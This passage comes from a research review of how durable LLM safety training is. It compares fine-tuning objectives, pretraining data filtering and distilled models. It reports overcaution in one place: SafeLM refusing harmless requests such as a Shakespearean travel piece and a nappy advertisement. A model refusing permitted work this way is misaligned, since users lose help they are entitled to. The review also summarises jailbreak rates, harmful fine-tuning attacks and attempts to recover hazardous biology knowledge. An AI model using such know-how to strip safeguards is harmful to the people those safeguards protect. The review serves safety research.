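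They also found that a few safety examples could repair the damage. Ten brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after the fine-tuning on 5,000. The engineers could therefore save a few examples of refusals for a final round of training, whichever method had taught their model to refuse.

### The objective of the later fine-tuning

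The bank can choose how to train on its own dialogues, but it cannot change how Meta trained Llama. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on five released chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using the same settings for each objective. Their experiment therefore varies the later fine-tuning and leaves the original safety training unchanged.

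After 25,000 tokens of training, the rate of successful jailbreaks depended mostly on which model the team had started from. By 400,000 tokens, models trained with the same objective had begun to show similar rates. Jailbreaks succeeded more often as training with SFT or DPO went on, and they succeeded least often with ORPO. A few thousand customer-service dialogues could easily contain 400,000 tokens, so the choice of objective might matter to the bank.

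ORPO's safety came with weaker results on the task. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, the Llama model fine-tuned with ORPO solved 60.0 per cent of the test problems, and 8.7 per cent of the jailbreaks against it succeeded. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 73.5 and 9.3 per cent. Inoculation prompting is SFT in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. If the bank chose inoculation prompting over ORPO, its model would solve 13.5 points more of the problems and have an ASR 0.6 points higher.

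The averages over all amounts of training are less clear than the results for the longest runs. For Llama on mathematics, ORPO had the lowest average ASR at 6.8 per cent, but SFT was second at 8.5 and DPO third at 9.1. SFT with a KL penalty, which Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend as one of the safer objectives, had the highest average at 11.5. On the other three subjects, the averages for all six objectives were between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with margins of error of nearly two points.

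The losses printed in the paper also differ from the usual ones. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The paper gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Standard DPO measures both probabilities against a reference model, and standard ORPO compares odds. If the team's code follows the printed formulas, the main difference between its DPO and its ORPO is the SFT term. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that this term keeps the model near its original behaviour. Meta added a similar term to DPO for Llama 3, so Meta's "DPO" may be closer to this experiment's ORPO than to its DPO.

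The training data also differed slightly between objectives. DPO and ORPO added unsafe answers marked as worse, which gave them some safety training that plain SFT lacked. This cannot fully explain ORPO's advantage, because DPO had those answers too and its results resembled SFT's.

### Different safety data and different starting models

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) varied both the data and the method on the same reasoning models. The table gives their scores on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, and safer answers score higher.

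| Training | Data | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| SFT | SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| SFT | R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Preference optimization | R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| SFT | STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.81 |

With the same data or prompts, changing the method shifted the score by 0.02 to 0.04, while changing the SFT data shifted it by up to 0.39 on the first model and 0.29 on the second. SafeChain, a dataset intended to make models safer, made Qwen3 much less safe. The method mattered more on AIR-Bench, a second safety test, where preference optimization on R2D-R1 gave Qwen3 a score of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for SFT on the same data.

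Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the better method, since it also preserved or improved most of the models' scores in mathematics and science. But their reinforcement learning used a separate reward model, trained on preference data that the SFT model never saw. The comparison therefore tests the whole procedure, including the reward model, rather than the learning algorithm alone. Jia and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again afterwards or use targeted adversarial attacks, so they cannot tell which improvements would last.

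The same safety data can also help one model far more than another. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started higher, but the DeepSeek model overtook it. Granite must therefore have started below 0.74, which left it room to improve. Jia and colleagues suspect that the data suited the DeepSeek model because another DeepSeek model had generated them. As evidence, they found that the DeepSeek model assigned higher probabilities than Granite did to the least likely tokens in the STAR-1 texts. The two models also have different architectures, which could explain part of the difference.

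Even models built from the same base model can respond differently to the same safety training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) applied ORPO with LoRA to two specialist versions of Llama-3-8B, one for medicine and one for finance, using the same public preference dataset. The medical model became about 15 per cent safer, while the finance model did not improve. If the bank applied a method that had worked on a medical model to a specialist finance model, it might gain nothing.

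### DPO with and without an SFT stage

Industrial recipes combine methods, so engineers also need to know whether DPO has the same effect after SFT as it has alone. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They took an older version of Cohere's Aya 23 8B that could already follow instructions and trained it with SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. About 15 per cent of the training examples concerned safety. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers in six languages, as judged by GPT-4 and by human annotators.

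| Training | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 56.7 |
| DPO only | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| SFT only | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 |

SFT alone gave the fewest harmful answers. Adding DPO after SFT made the model slightly more harmful, according to both GPT-4 and the human annotators. This combination still gave fewer harmful answers than DPO alone, so the SFT stage helped. DPO did improve general quality. The model's answers beat those of its starting point 71 per cent of the time after both stages, compared with 67 per cent after SFT alone.

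These four models make up the complete set that the invented example of preference training and safety data lacked. Let $D$ be 1 for a model with DPO and $S$ be 1 for a model with the extra SFT stage. GPT-4's percentages then give

$$\text{harmful answers} = 30.8 - 8.5\,D - 19.6\,S + 11.7\,DS.$$

DPO alone lowered the rate by 8.5 points, but after SFT it raised the rate by 3.2 points ($-8.5 + 11.7$). SFT had already removed most of the harmful answers, which could explain a smaller benefit from DPO but not an increase in the rate. Someone who had tested DPO only on the original model would have wrongly predicted that it would also lower the rate after SFT.

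The effect of adding DPO to SFT also depended on the safety data. In another comparison, Aakanksha and colleagues used only safety data about harms specific to a particular culture, and DPO lowered the rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind from 10.9 to 7.6 per cent. When the safety data also covered harms that people recognize everywhere, DPO made almost no difference on the same requests (10.5 per cent before and 10.6 after).

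The experiment tests the effect of including an SFT stage, not the order of the stages. The model with both stages also had more training in total than either of the others. To separate order from amount, the team would have needed a fourth trained model with DPO first and SFT second. The team did not fine-tune any of the models afterwards, so the results cover only initial safety.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a final stage of safety training can improve a model's test scores at release but make its safety less durable. An extra stage of 256 safety examples reduced Llama's harmful answers from 6.2 per cent to zero, yet after further training on 100 harmless examples, this version was 10 points more harmful than the model without the extra stage. The same happened on Qwen2.5, and on both models with a second harmless dataset. With LoRA, it happened on Llama but not on Qwen2.5.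 The size of the last stage probably matters too, since the version with 10,000 safety examples was less harmful than the one with 256 in all four full-weight comparisons.

### From small experiments to industrial recipes

None of these experiments changed only the training method. The table lists what else differed in the main comparisons and whether the researchers fine-tuned the models after safety training.

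| Experiment | Starting point | Other differences between methods | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three base models | ORPO had fewer prompts and rejected answers | No |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after SFT | PPO used a reward model and its own answers | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, already post-trained for SFT | Data, epochs and learning rate | Yes |
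| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Five released chat models | DPO and ORPO had unsafe answers to learn from | The methods were the later fine-tuning |
| Jia and colleagues | Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning used a reward model | No |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Aya 23 8B | Two stages meant more training | No |

Some of these differences are unavoidable. A preference method needs rejected answers, but using the same texts for SFT would train the model to imitate bad answers. Identical settings can also be unfair, because a learning rate that suits SFT may be too high for DPO. Researchers can search for the best settings for each method, as Hossain and colleagues did for attacks, but the settings then differ between methods.

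The experiments are also much smaller than industrial training runs. With 20,000 examples, three epochs and batches of 128, each SFT run by Nguyen and colleagues took about 470 steps. Meta's SFT for the largest Llama 3 models ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps, and Meta did six rounds of SFT and DPO. Small differences between methods might grow or disappear over that many rounds.

In Llama 3's recipe, DPO in one round could influence the SFT data for the next. A single-stage experiment also misses this influence, because its dataset is fixed and DPO can only change the weights. The measured effect of DPO could therefore be too small, or too large if later SFT would have taught the same refusals anyway.

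Chance also complicates these comparisons. The confidence intervals that Nguyen and colleagues report reflect the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 7 per cent of a set of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Retraining the model could change its behaviour more, since Chang and colleagues found that even the order of post-training examples affected how well models resisted jailbreaks.

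Small experiments are better at ruling out general claims than at ranking methods for a large developer. For example, the reversal in the Aya experiment shows that DPO does not always make a model safer. But the advantage of ORPO over SFT on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to what Meta or Alibaba would gain by replacing one stage of a recipe with ORPO.

The bank's engineers could get a more useful answer from a small experiment tailored to their question. They would train one copy of a base model with SFT alone and another with SFT followed by DPO, using the same safety prompts and preferred answers. A third version, with additional SFT in place of DPO, would show whether a second stage helps only because it adds training. They would repeat each version with several random seeds, then measure refusals and general ability before and after fine-tuning every model with LoRA on the customer-service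 dialogues. With three seeds per version, this would take nine safety-training runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their training on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, so a small team could run an experiment of this size.

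## What pretraining data and model size do to durable safety

The two models the bank downloaded came from different base models, whereas the nine training runs suggested for it would all start from the same one. The developers trained each model on trillions of tokens before safety training, and their reports show that pretraining varies along with the post-training method. To find out whether pretraining also affects durability, and is therefore a real confounder, researchers have to change a model's pretraining or size and keep the later training the same.

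### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and explain it by treating a language model as a program for compressing text, which uses shorter codes for more probable text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ needs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. The training loss is a sum of the same logarithms, so a model with a lower loss compresses its training text better.

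A model with a limited number of parameters cannot compress everything perfectly. If it has to fit one huge dataset and one small one, it does best overall by favouring the huge one. Ji and colleagues take $\mathcal{D}_1$ to be the pretraining data and $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and work out what happens when a little further fine-tuning disturbs the model. Their result is

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{P}_{p_\theta}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big).$$

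Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is how much further the disturbance moves the model's probabilities from those of that dataset, and $F$ is the strength of the disturbance, which is the same for both datasets. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weak spring stretches much more than the stiff one. If the pretraining data had 15 trillion tokens and the safety data 150 million (an invented figure), fine-tuning would move the model 100,000 times as far from its safety data as from its pretraining data, to within a constant factor.

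That number shouldn't be taken literally. The proof assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, but developers use them one after another. It also assumes that the texts in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this second assumption the main weakness of their theory. Real fine-tuning can also damage what the model learned in pretraining more than the formula suggests. In tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, fine-tuning quickly lowered Llama's MMLU score, and much of what MMLU tests is learned in pretraining.

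Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three checkpoints during an SFT run and had each one write answers. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier checkpoints may simply have written text that was easier to learn.

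The second experiment is closer to the bank's problem. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers started out safest, but they lost safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. Their higher starting scores left more room to fall, but don't explain why they finished below the rest.

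Guo and colleagues' results only partly agree with this. A few extra safety examples left Llama more harmful after harmless fine-tuning, as Ji and colleagues would predict, but a much larger number left it less harmful. The two results could both be right, because Guo and colleagues used harmless data for the later fine-tuning and Ji and colleagues used harmful data.

The formula has no term for the training method. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they used DPO instead of SFT, and concluded that the choice of algorithm does not affect elasticity. However, they used DPO only to undo the earlier training, on a task about the tone of film reviews. The earlier training was always SFT, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals learned through DPO disappear as quickly as those learned through SFT.

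### Model size and the amount of pretraining data

If the pull of pretraining is real, it should be stronger in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested this with checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They gave each checkpoint the same positive training and then the same negative training. The more pretraining a checkpoint had, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. Checkpoints taken after 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens showed the same trend on film reviews.

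This is fairly good evidence, because the checkpoints share an architecture, a developer and a post-training process. But developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so a later checkpoint may differ from an earlier one in more than the amount of text it was trained on.

The evidence on size is weaker. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost their positive training faster at first. The models were trained separately, so something other than size could have caused the difference. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed elasticity, but only in the film-review test. The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues attacked were no safer than the small ones after harmful fine-tuning, though their higher scores may partly reflect better-written answers.

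Taken at face value, these results imply that Qwen3 8B should lose its safety training faster than Llama 3 8B, which had less than half as much pretraining. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the two models' worst-case scores. Nearly every model scored about the same under that attack, so the finding can't settle the question, but it doesn't suggest that the number of tokens determines which family is more durable.

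Even comparisons within one model family can mix up the effects of model size and pretraining data. Google trained the larger versions of Gemma 3 on more text, so if they lost their refusals faster, the cause could be their size or their extra pretraining. Alibaba avoided this problem by using about the same amount of text for every size of Qwen3, but it post-trained the flagships differently from the smaller models.

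### Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining

The strongest evidence that pretraining affects durability comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They tested whether a model that never learned a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse, even for someone who could change its weights. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

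The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. It removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A second version used a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed, such as ordinary biology papers, and so removed only 5 per cent in that phase. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

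The team measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models 34 and 35 per cent, where guessing would score 25. On a harder version that did not show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge hardly suffered, with the model with the classifier scoring 44.7 per cent on MMLU, compared with 45.7 for the unfiltered one.

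O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

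Unlike a comparison of Llama with Gemma, this experiment identifies a cause. The team chose which models got filtered data and kept almost everything else the same, so the filtering must explain nearly all of the difference. (The filtered models repeated a small amount of text to make up for what the filter had removed.)

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one subject and one model size, tested knowledge only through questions with fixed answers, and trained on much less text than commercial developers use. Stronger attacks might recover more dangerous knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

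They also point out that 10,000 steps is not a large number in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run many more. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The biology test's creators reported spending more than 200,000 dollars on it and its accompanying datasets.

### Missing knowledge and the habit of refusing

A model can fail to help with a burglary because it refuses or because it knows nothing useful about locks. Fine-tuning it to comply removes the refusal but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no chat training, so they had no trained refusals for fine-tuning to remove. The experiment shows that ignorance can be durable, but it doesn't test whether refusals can be.

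StrongREJECT scores don't always distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that refuses, because a vague and unconvincing answer scores almost as low as a refusal. A model that knew little but agreed to every request after fine-tuning could therefore look as durable as one that still refused. Readers can tell them apart when a study reports refusal rates as well as overall scores, as Hossain and colleagues did.

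O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering pretraining data would not make refusals durable. They tested this with two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models that another team had trained, one on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful material. They fine-tuned both on harmful examples. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of bad behaviour. The team warns that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

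O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that removing documents works for precise facts about a subject because a model can learn those facts only from the few documents that contain them. But being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. Some exposure to harmful text may even help a model recognize what it should refuse. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

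In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering out a whole area of science can make safeguards more durable, while filtering out toxic text or very narrow scientific topics does not. Several researchers, including Casper and O'Brien, worked on both papers, so this is not fully independent support. The review also cites a case where filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

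The distinction helps interpret an odd result among released models. Gemma 2 9B hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful answers with adapters, but it gave mostly unsafe answers after ORPO. The model could evidently produce such answers all along, so missing knowledge, for example from Google filtering its pretraining data, is unlikely to be the main reason it resisted the adapters.

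### Safety examples in pretraining

A developer can rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They used a language model to produce about 100 billion tokens by rewriting harmful web pages to explain the danger or the history behind them. They also turned the worst pages into conversations where one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, and then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they inserted a marker into harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such text.

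With all these measures, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the model, SafeLM, also refused some harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that it declined to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, and that it would not help with an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. These two examples do not establish how often this happens, but they show that refusals learned in pretraining can be as clumsy as those learned later.

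Some of the same researchers then ran the experiment most relevant to comparing released models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied only when the rewritten text and refusals first appeared. One model trained on them from the start, two trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. Every model then went through the same post-training, which included refusals, and one pass of fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems.

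The models differed in safety at every stage, most clearly after the mathematics stage. With ordinary text generation, the model whose safety material was introduced after 20 per cent of pretraining kept its safety best. All four models would have looked identical in a table of post-training methods. If one had come from Meta and another from Google, a researcher might well have credited the difference in safety to DPO or RLHF.

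The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a model does not learn to refuse harmful requests when filtering has removed them all from its training data.

The exact timing is less certain than the general point. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that saw the safety material earlier also saw more of it, but they argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation because more of it did not consistently make a model safer. The spread they report seems to come from generating answers five times, not from repeating the pretraining. The random seed mattered a lot in the tests by Chang and colleagues, so some of the differences between the four models could be luck.

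The best timing also depended on how the models generated text. Sam and colleagues tried a method that drops a draft answer when the model predicts the marker for harmful text. With this method, the model that saw the safety material from the start did best after the mathematics, so the same four models would rank differently.

### Base models that already refuse

Developers may have added material of this kind to their own pretraining data. Some base models now refuse harmful requests, whereas *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) could still state that base models do not. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Qwen refused 97.5 per cent, Llama 47.5 per cent and Ministral 29.5 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Qwen was the safest of their three base models before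 they trained any of them.

The researchers suggest that developers may have filtered the pretraining data or added safety examples to it. *Beyond Safe Data* added short reflections about safety to the pretraining text, which lowered a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9 per cent to 2.9, and to 1.0 in a second version. This shows that pretraining can make a base model safer without any post-training, but not that Alibaba did anything similar.

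A base model could also learn to refuse by accident. The web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, including refusals, and both Qwen3 and Ministral 3 learned from other models during pretraining. Developers also often add instructions and answers towards the end of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this, and such text made up about a fifth of the data in their final phase. A model described as a "base model" may therefore have already trained on chat-style text, and nobody outside the companies can tell which of these sources, if any, taught the Qwen model to refuse.

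High refusal rates in base models make it harder to measure what post-training contributes. If a base model already refuses 97.5 per cent of a set of requests, post-training can add at most 2.5 percentage points. A gain that small makes it hard to estimate what share survives fine-tuning. Measuring that share would require harder requests, which the base model refuses less often.

Tests by Hossain and colleagues offer little support for the idea that refusals from pretraining last longer. The idea follows from Ji and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned models drift back towards their pretraining, since a model whose base refuses should then drift back towards refusing. But after harmful fine-tuning, the base version of Qwen3 8B seldom refused, and no more often than the post-trained version. Harmless fine-tuning is a milder test and might give a different result. If refusals from pretraining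 did survive it, Qwen models would look durable for a reason that has nothing to do with GRPO.

### What the four families disclose about their pretraining data

Researchers could at least try a rough adjustment for the number of pretraining tokens, since the developers have published it for several of these models.

Developers disclose too little about how they filter pretraining data for outsiders to compare their filtering. *Deep Ignorance* lists several developers, including Meta and Google, that mention removing harmful text, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Alibaba labelled Qwen3's pretraining text for safety, but the labels don't show what it did with the unsafe part. Knowing that two developers "filtered" their data is not enough to compare them, because even the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed different amounts,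 and a filter for toxic language may not remove any knowledge of biology.

Safety examples in pretraining are even harder to account for. Outsiders do not know how many refusals Qwen3's synthetic pretraining text contained, or whether Gemma 3's unnamed teacher had learned to refuse. The experiment by Sam and colleagues suggests they would also need to know when any such examples first appeared in pretraining.

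Outsiders can measure some effects of these choices. O'Brien and colleagues tested several released models on their biology questions. The base version of Gemma 3 4B scored 52 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 65 per cent, both above the 43 per cent scored by the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. Whatever Google and Meta removed, these models still have some knowledge of the subject. The bank's engineers could run a similar check, and could also count how often each base model refuses before any post-training. But two base models with the same scores on both tests might still respond differently to fine-tuning, as models with different pretraining did in the experiments by Ji and colleagues, and the engineers would find no published figure for the size of that difference.

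## Models with a shared base or published training stages

The bank's engineers cannot repeat Meta's or Alibaba's post-training, and the small experiments they could run leave out much of an industrial recipe. They can instead compare some of the models already released. Different developers have post-trained the same base model in different ways, so pretraining cannot explain the differences between the resulting models. A few developers have also published the weights from the end of each post-training stage.

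### Llama and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In 2025 DeepSeek released several Llama and Qwen models that it had fine-tuned on reasoning and answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models, including some of these, and combined the results of 46 tests into nine scores from 0 to 100. The table gives five of the scores. Higher is always better, so a high over-refusal score means that a model refuses few harmless requests.

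| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | R1 version of Llama 3.1 8B | R1 version of Qwen2.5 14B | R1 version of Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 65.6 |
| Robustness to unusual style | 79.4 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 86.4 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 59.4 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Over-refusal | 90.3 | 89.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |

The study's most striking result is the fall in the adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures accuracy on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive after someone has subtly altered its wording, and does not measure refusals. The safety alignment score, which does cover harmful requests, fell much less.

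A score of 2.6 is also suspiciously low. These tasks offer two or three possible answers, so guessing would normally get a third to a half of them right. Altered texts can mislead a model into scoring lower, but the R1 version of Llama may instead have failed to give usable answers. Deniz and colleagues cut off responses at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches a conclusion. The R1 version of Qwen3 did well under the same limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. A count of unfinished answers would help show how much the limit lowered Llama's score.

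Deniz and colleagues blame the type of distillation. Alibaba's small Qwen3 models trained partly on their own answers (on-policy distillation), but DeepSeek's students only imitated finished answers from R1. According to Deniz and colleagues, this made them overconfident, so that a small change in wording could flip their answer. But imitation need not have that effect. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $\pi_\theta$ for the student's, the average loss is

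$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the teacher's uncertainty, which training the student does not change. The second term is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its uncertainty. A student can still become overconfident if it trains many times on a single answer per prompt, but then the repetition would be the cause.

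The team also compared the models' internal activations on 50 altered film reviews. The R1 version's activations had an average similarity of only 0.09 to those of the original Llama, where 1 means the same direction. The figure was 0.83 for Cogito, a version of the same Llama that another developer distilled by a method called IDA. R1 distillation evidently changed the model more, though similarity does not measure overconfidence. The difference may partly arise because one model was about to write out its reasoning and the other its answer.

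### What a shared base removes

Two models with the same base have the same pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer and size, so comparing them avoids several of the confounders in comparing Gemma 2 with Llama 3.1. Everything after pretraining can still differ, and how much it differs depends on which checkpoint the second developer started from.

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model, $\theta_I$ the developer's own instruct version and $D_{\text{R1}}$ the answers from R1. DeepSeek could have produced a distilled model in either of two ways:

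$$\theta_A = \text{SFT}(\theta_0, D_{\text{R1}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_B = \text{SFT}(\theta_I, D_{\text{R1}}).$$

Comparing $\theta_B$ with $\theta_I$ shows what distillation did to a model that already had safety training. The comparison of $\theta_A$ with $\theta_I$ is between two complete recipes. Because $\theta_A$ never had the original developer's safety training, its low safety score does not mean that distillation removed anything.

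*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built its R1 versions from the base version of Qwen2.5 14B but the instruct version of the 70B Llama. The "base" Llama 3.1 8B in the comparison by Deniz and colleagues is almost certainly Meta's Instruct version, since a true base model would hardly score 96.6 on safety. DeepSeek probably began its own 8B version from Meta's base weights. If so, that R1 version never had Meta's refusal training, and the 23-point gap in safety reflects the difference between Meta's whole post-training and DeepSeek's.

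The 70B Llama is a better case for studying the loss of safety behaviour. When Li and colleagues added text to the harmful requests in one test set to encourage compliance, the original model answered 7.9 per cent of them harmfully and DeepSeek's distilled version 58.6 per cent. They name the starting model as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but it was probably the later Llama 3.3, in which case some of the gap could be a difference between Meta's own versions. The comparison is still close to a natural experiment in durability, because DeepSeek fine-tuned a safety-trained model to improve its reasoning and many of its refusals seem to have disappeared.

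DeepSeek's 70B distillation is still a single case, so it can't show how safety training methods compare. DeepSeek would have had to put a second 70B model, with the same base but different safety training, through the same distillation. Both studies were designed to measure how models respond to prompts, including jailbreaks, not how much of their safety remains after a specified amount of fine-tuning.

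Distillation also does not always make a model easier to mislead. Li and colleagues tested 32 models from 13 families and ranked the R1-distilled ones below their starting models overall, but their ranking uses the most successful of several attacks on each test set. On another test set, when they added encouraging text to the request, the share of unsafe responses was 16 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 9 per cent for its R1 version. When they instead wrote the opening of the model's reply, the shares were almost equal, at 36 and 37 per cent.

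### Is alignment strategy the main cause?

Deniz and colleagues conclude that post-training strategy is the main factor in how a model balances safety and usefulness. The same-base comparisons support only the weaker claim that post-training can change a model a great deal. Showing that it is the main factor would also require measuring how much the results change when the base model varies and the post-training stays the same.

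The R1 versions allow a rough check, because DeepSeek trained all three to imitate R1. It distilled Qwen3 some months after the others, however, so the training data may also have changed. Their adversarial robustness scores range from 2.6 to 65.6, a wider gap than the one between Llama 3.1 8B and its R1 version. By the same reasoning, one could call the starting model the primary cause. But on safety alignment, the three R1 versions differ by 15 points, less than the 23 points between the two Llamas, so which factor looks more important depends on the score.

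The evidence that small size makes models less safe is not much stronger. Deniz and colleagues found that the average of nine scores rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that, and they suggest that smaller models may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour. But the average includes skills such as writing secure code. On safety alignment alone, Qwen3.5 scored 94.8 at 0.8 billion parameters and 85.6 at 27 billion, while Gemma 3 stayed between 92.7 and 93.8 at every size. They also assumed that all sizes in a family had the same post-training, which is not true of Qwen3.

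*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that post-training matters. It compares several assistants built on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. On an average of six safety tests, where higher is safer, Hermes 3 scored 57.9, Meta's Instruct model 76.5 and the paper's own Tülu 3 model 88.3. Because these models share a base, pretraining cannot explain the 30-point range. The comparison favours Tülu 3, since the team used these tests during development. The team kept a second set of tests unseen for every other skill, but not for safety.

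"Strategy" is also too broad a word for the engineers' purposes. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the 8B model twice, with the same method, base model and general data, but left the safety datasets out of one run. The model's safety score was 93.1 with those datasets and 74.7 without them. Even without them, it scored about as high as Meta's Instruct model of the same size (75.2), presumably because some of the general data contained refusals.

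### Instruct and reasoning versions of one base

Some developers publish both an instruct model and a reasoning model built on the same base. Li and colleagues found that the instruct version of Ministral 3 14B was consistently safer than the reasoning version, but they didn't see this pattern in any of the other families. For two Qwen3 models with the same split, the reasoning version was less safe under ordinary conditions but more resistant when the researchers wrote the opening of its reply.

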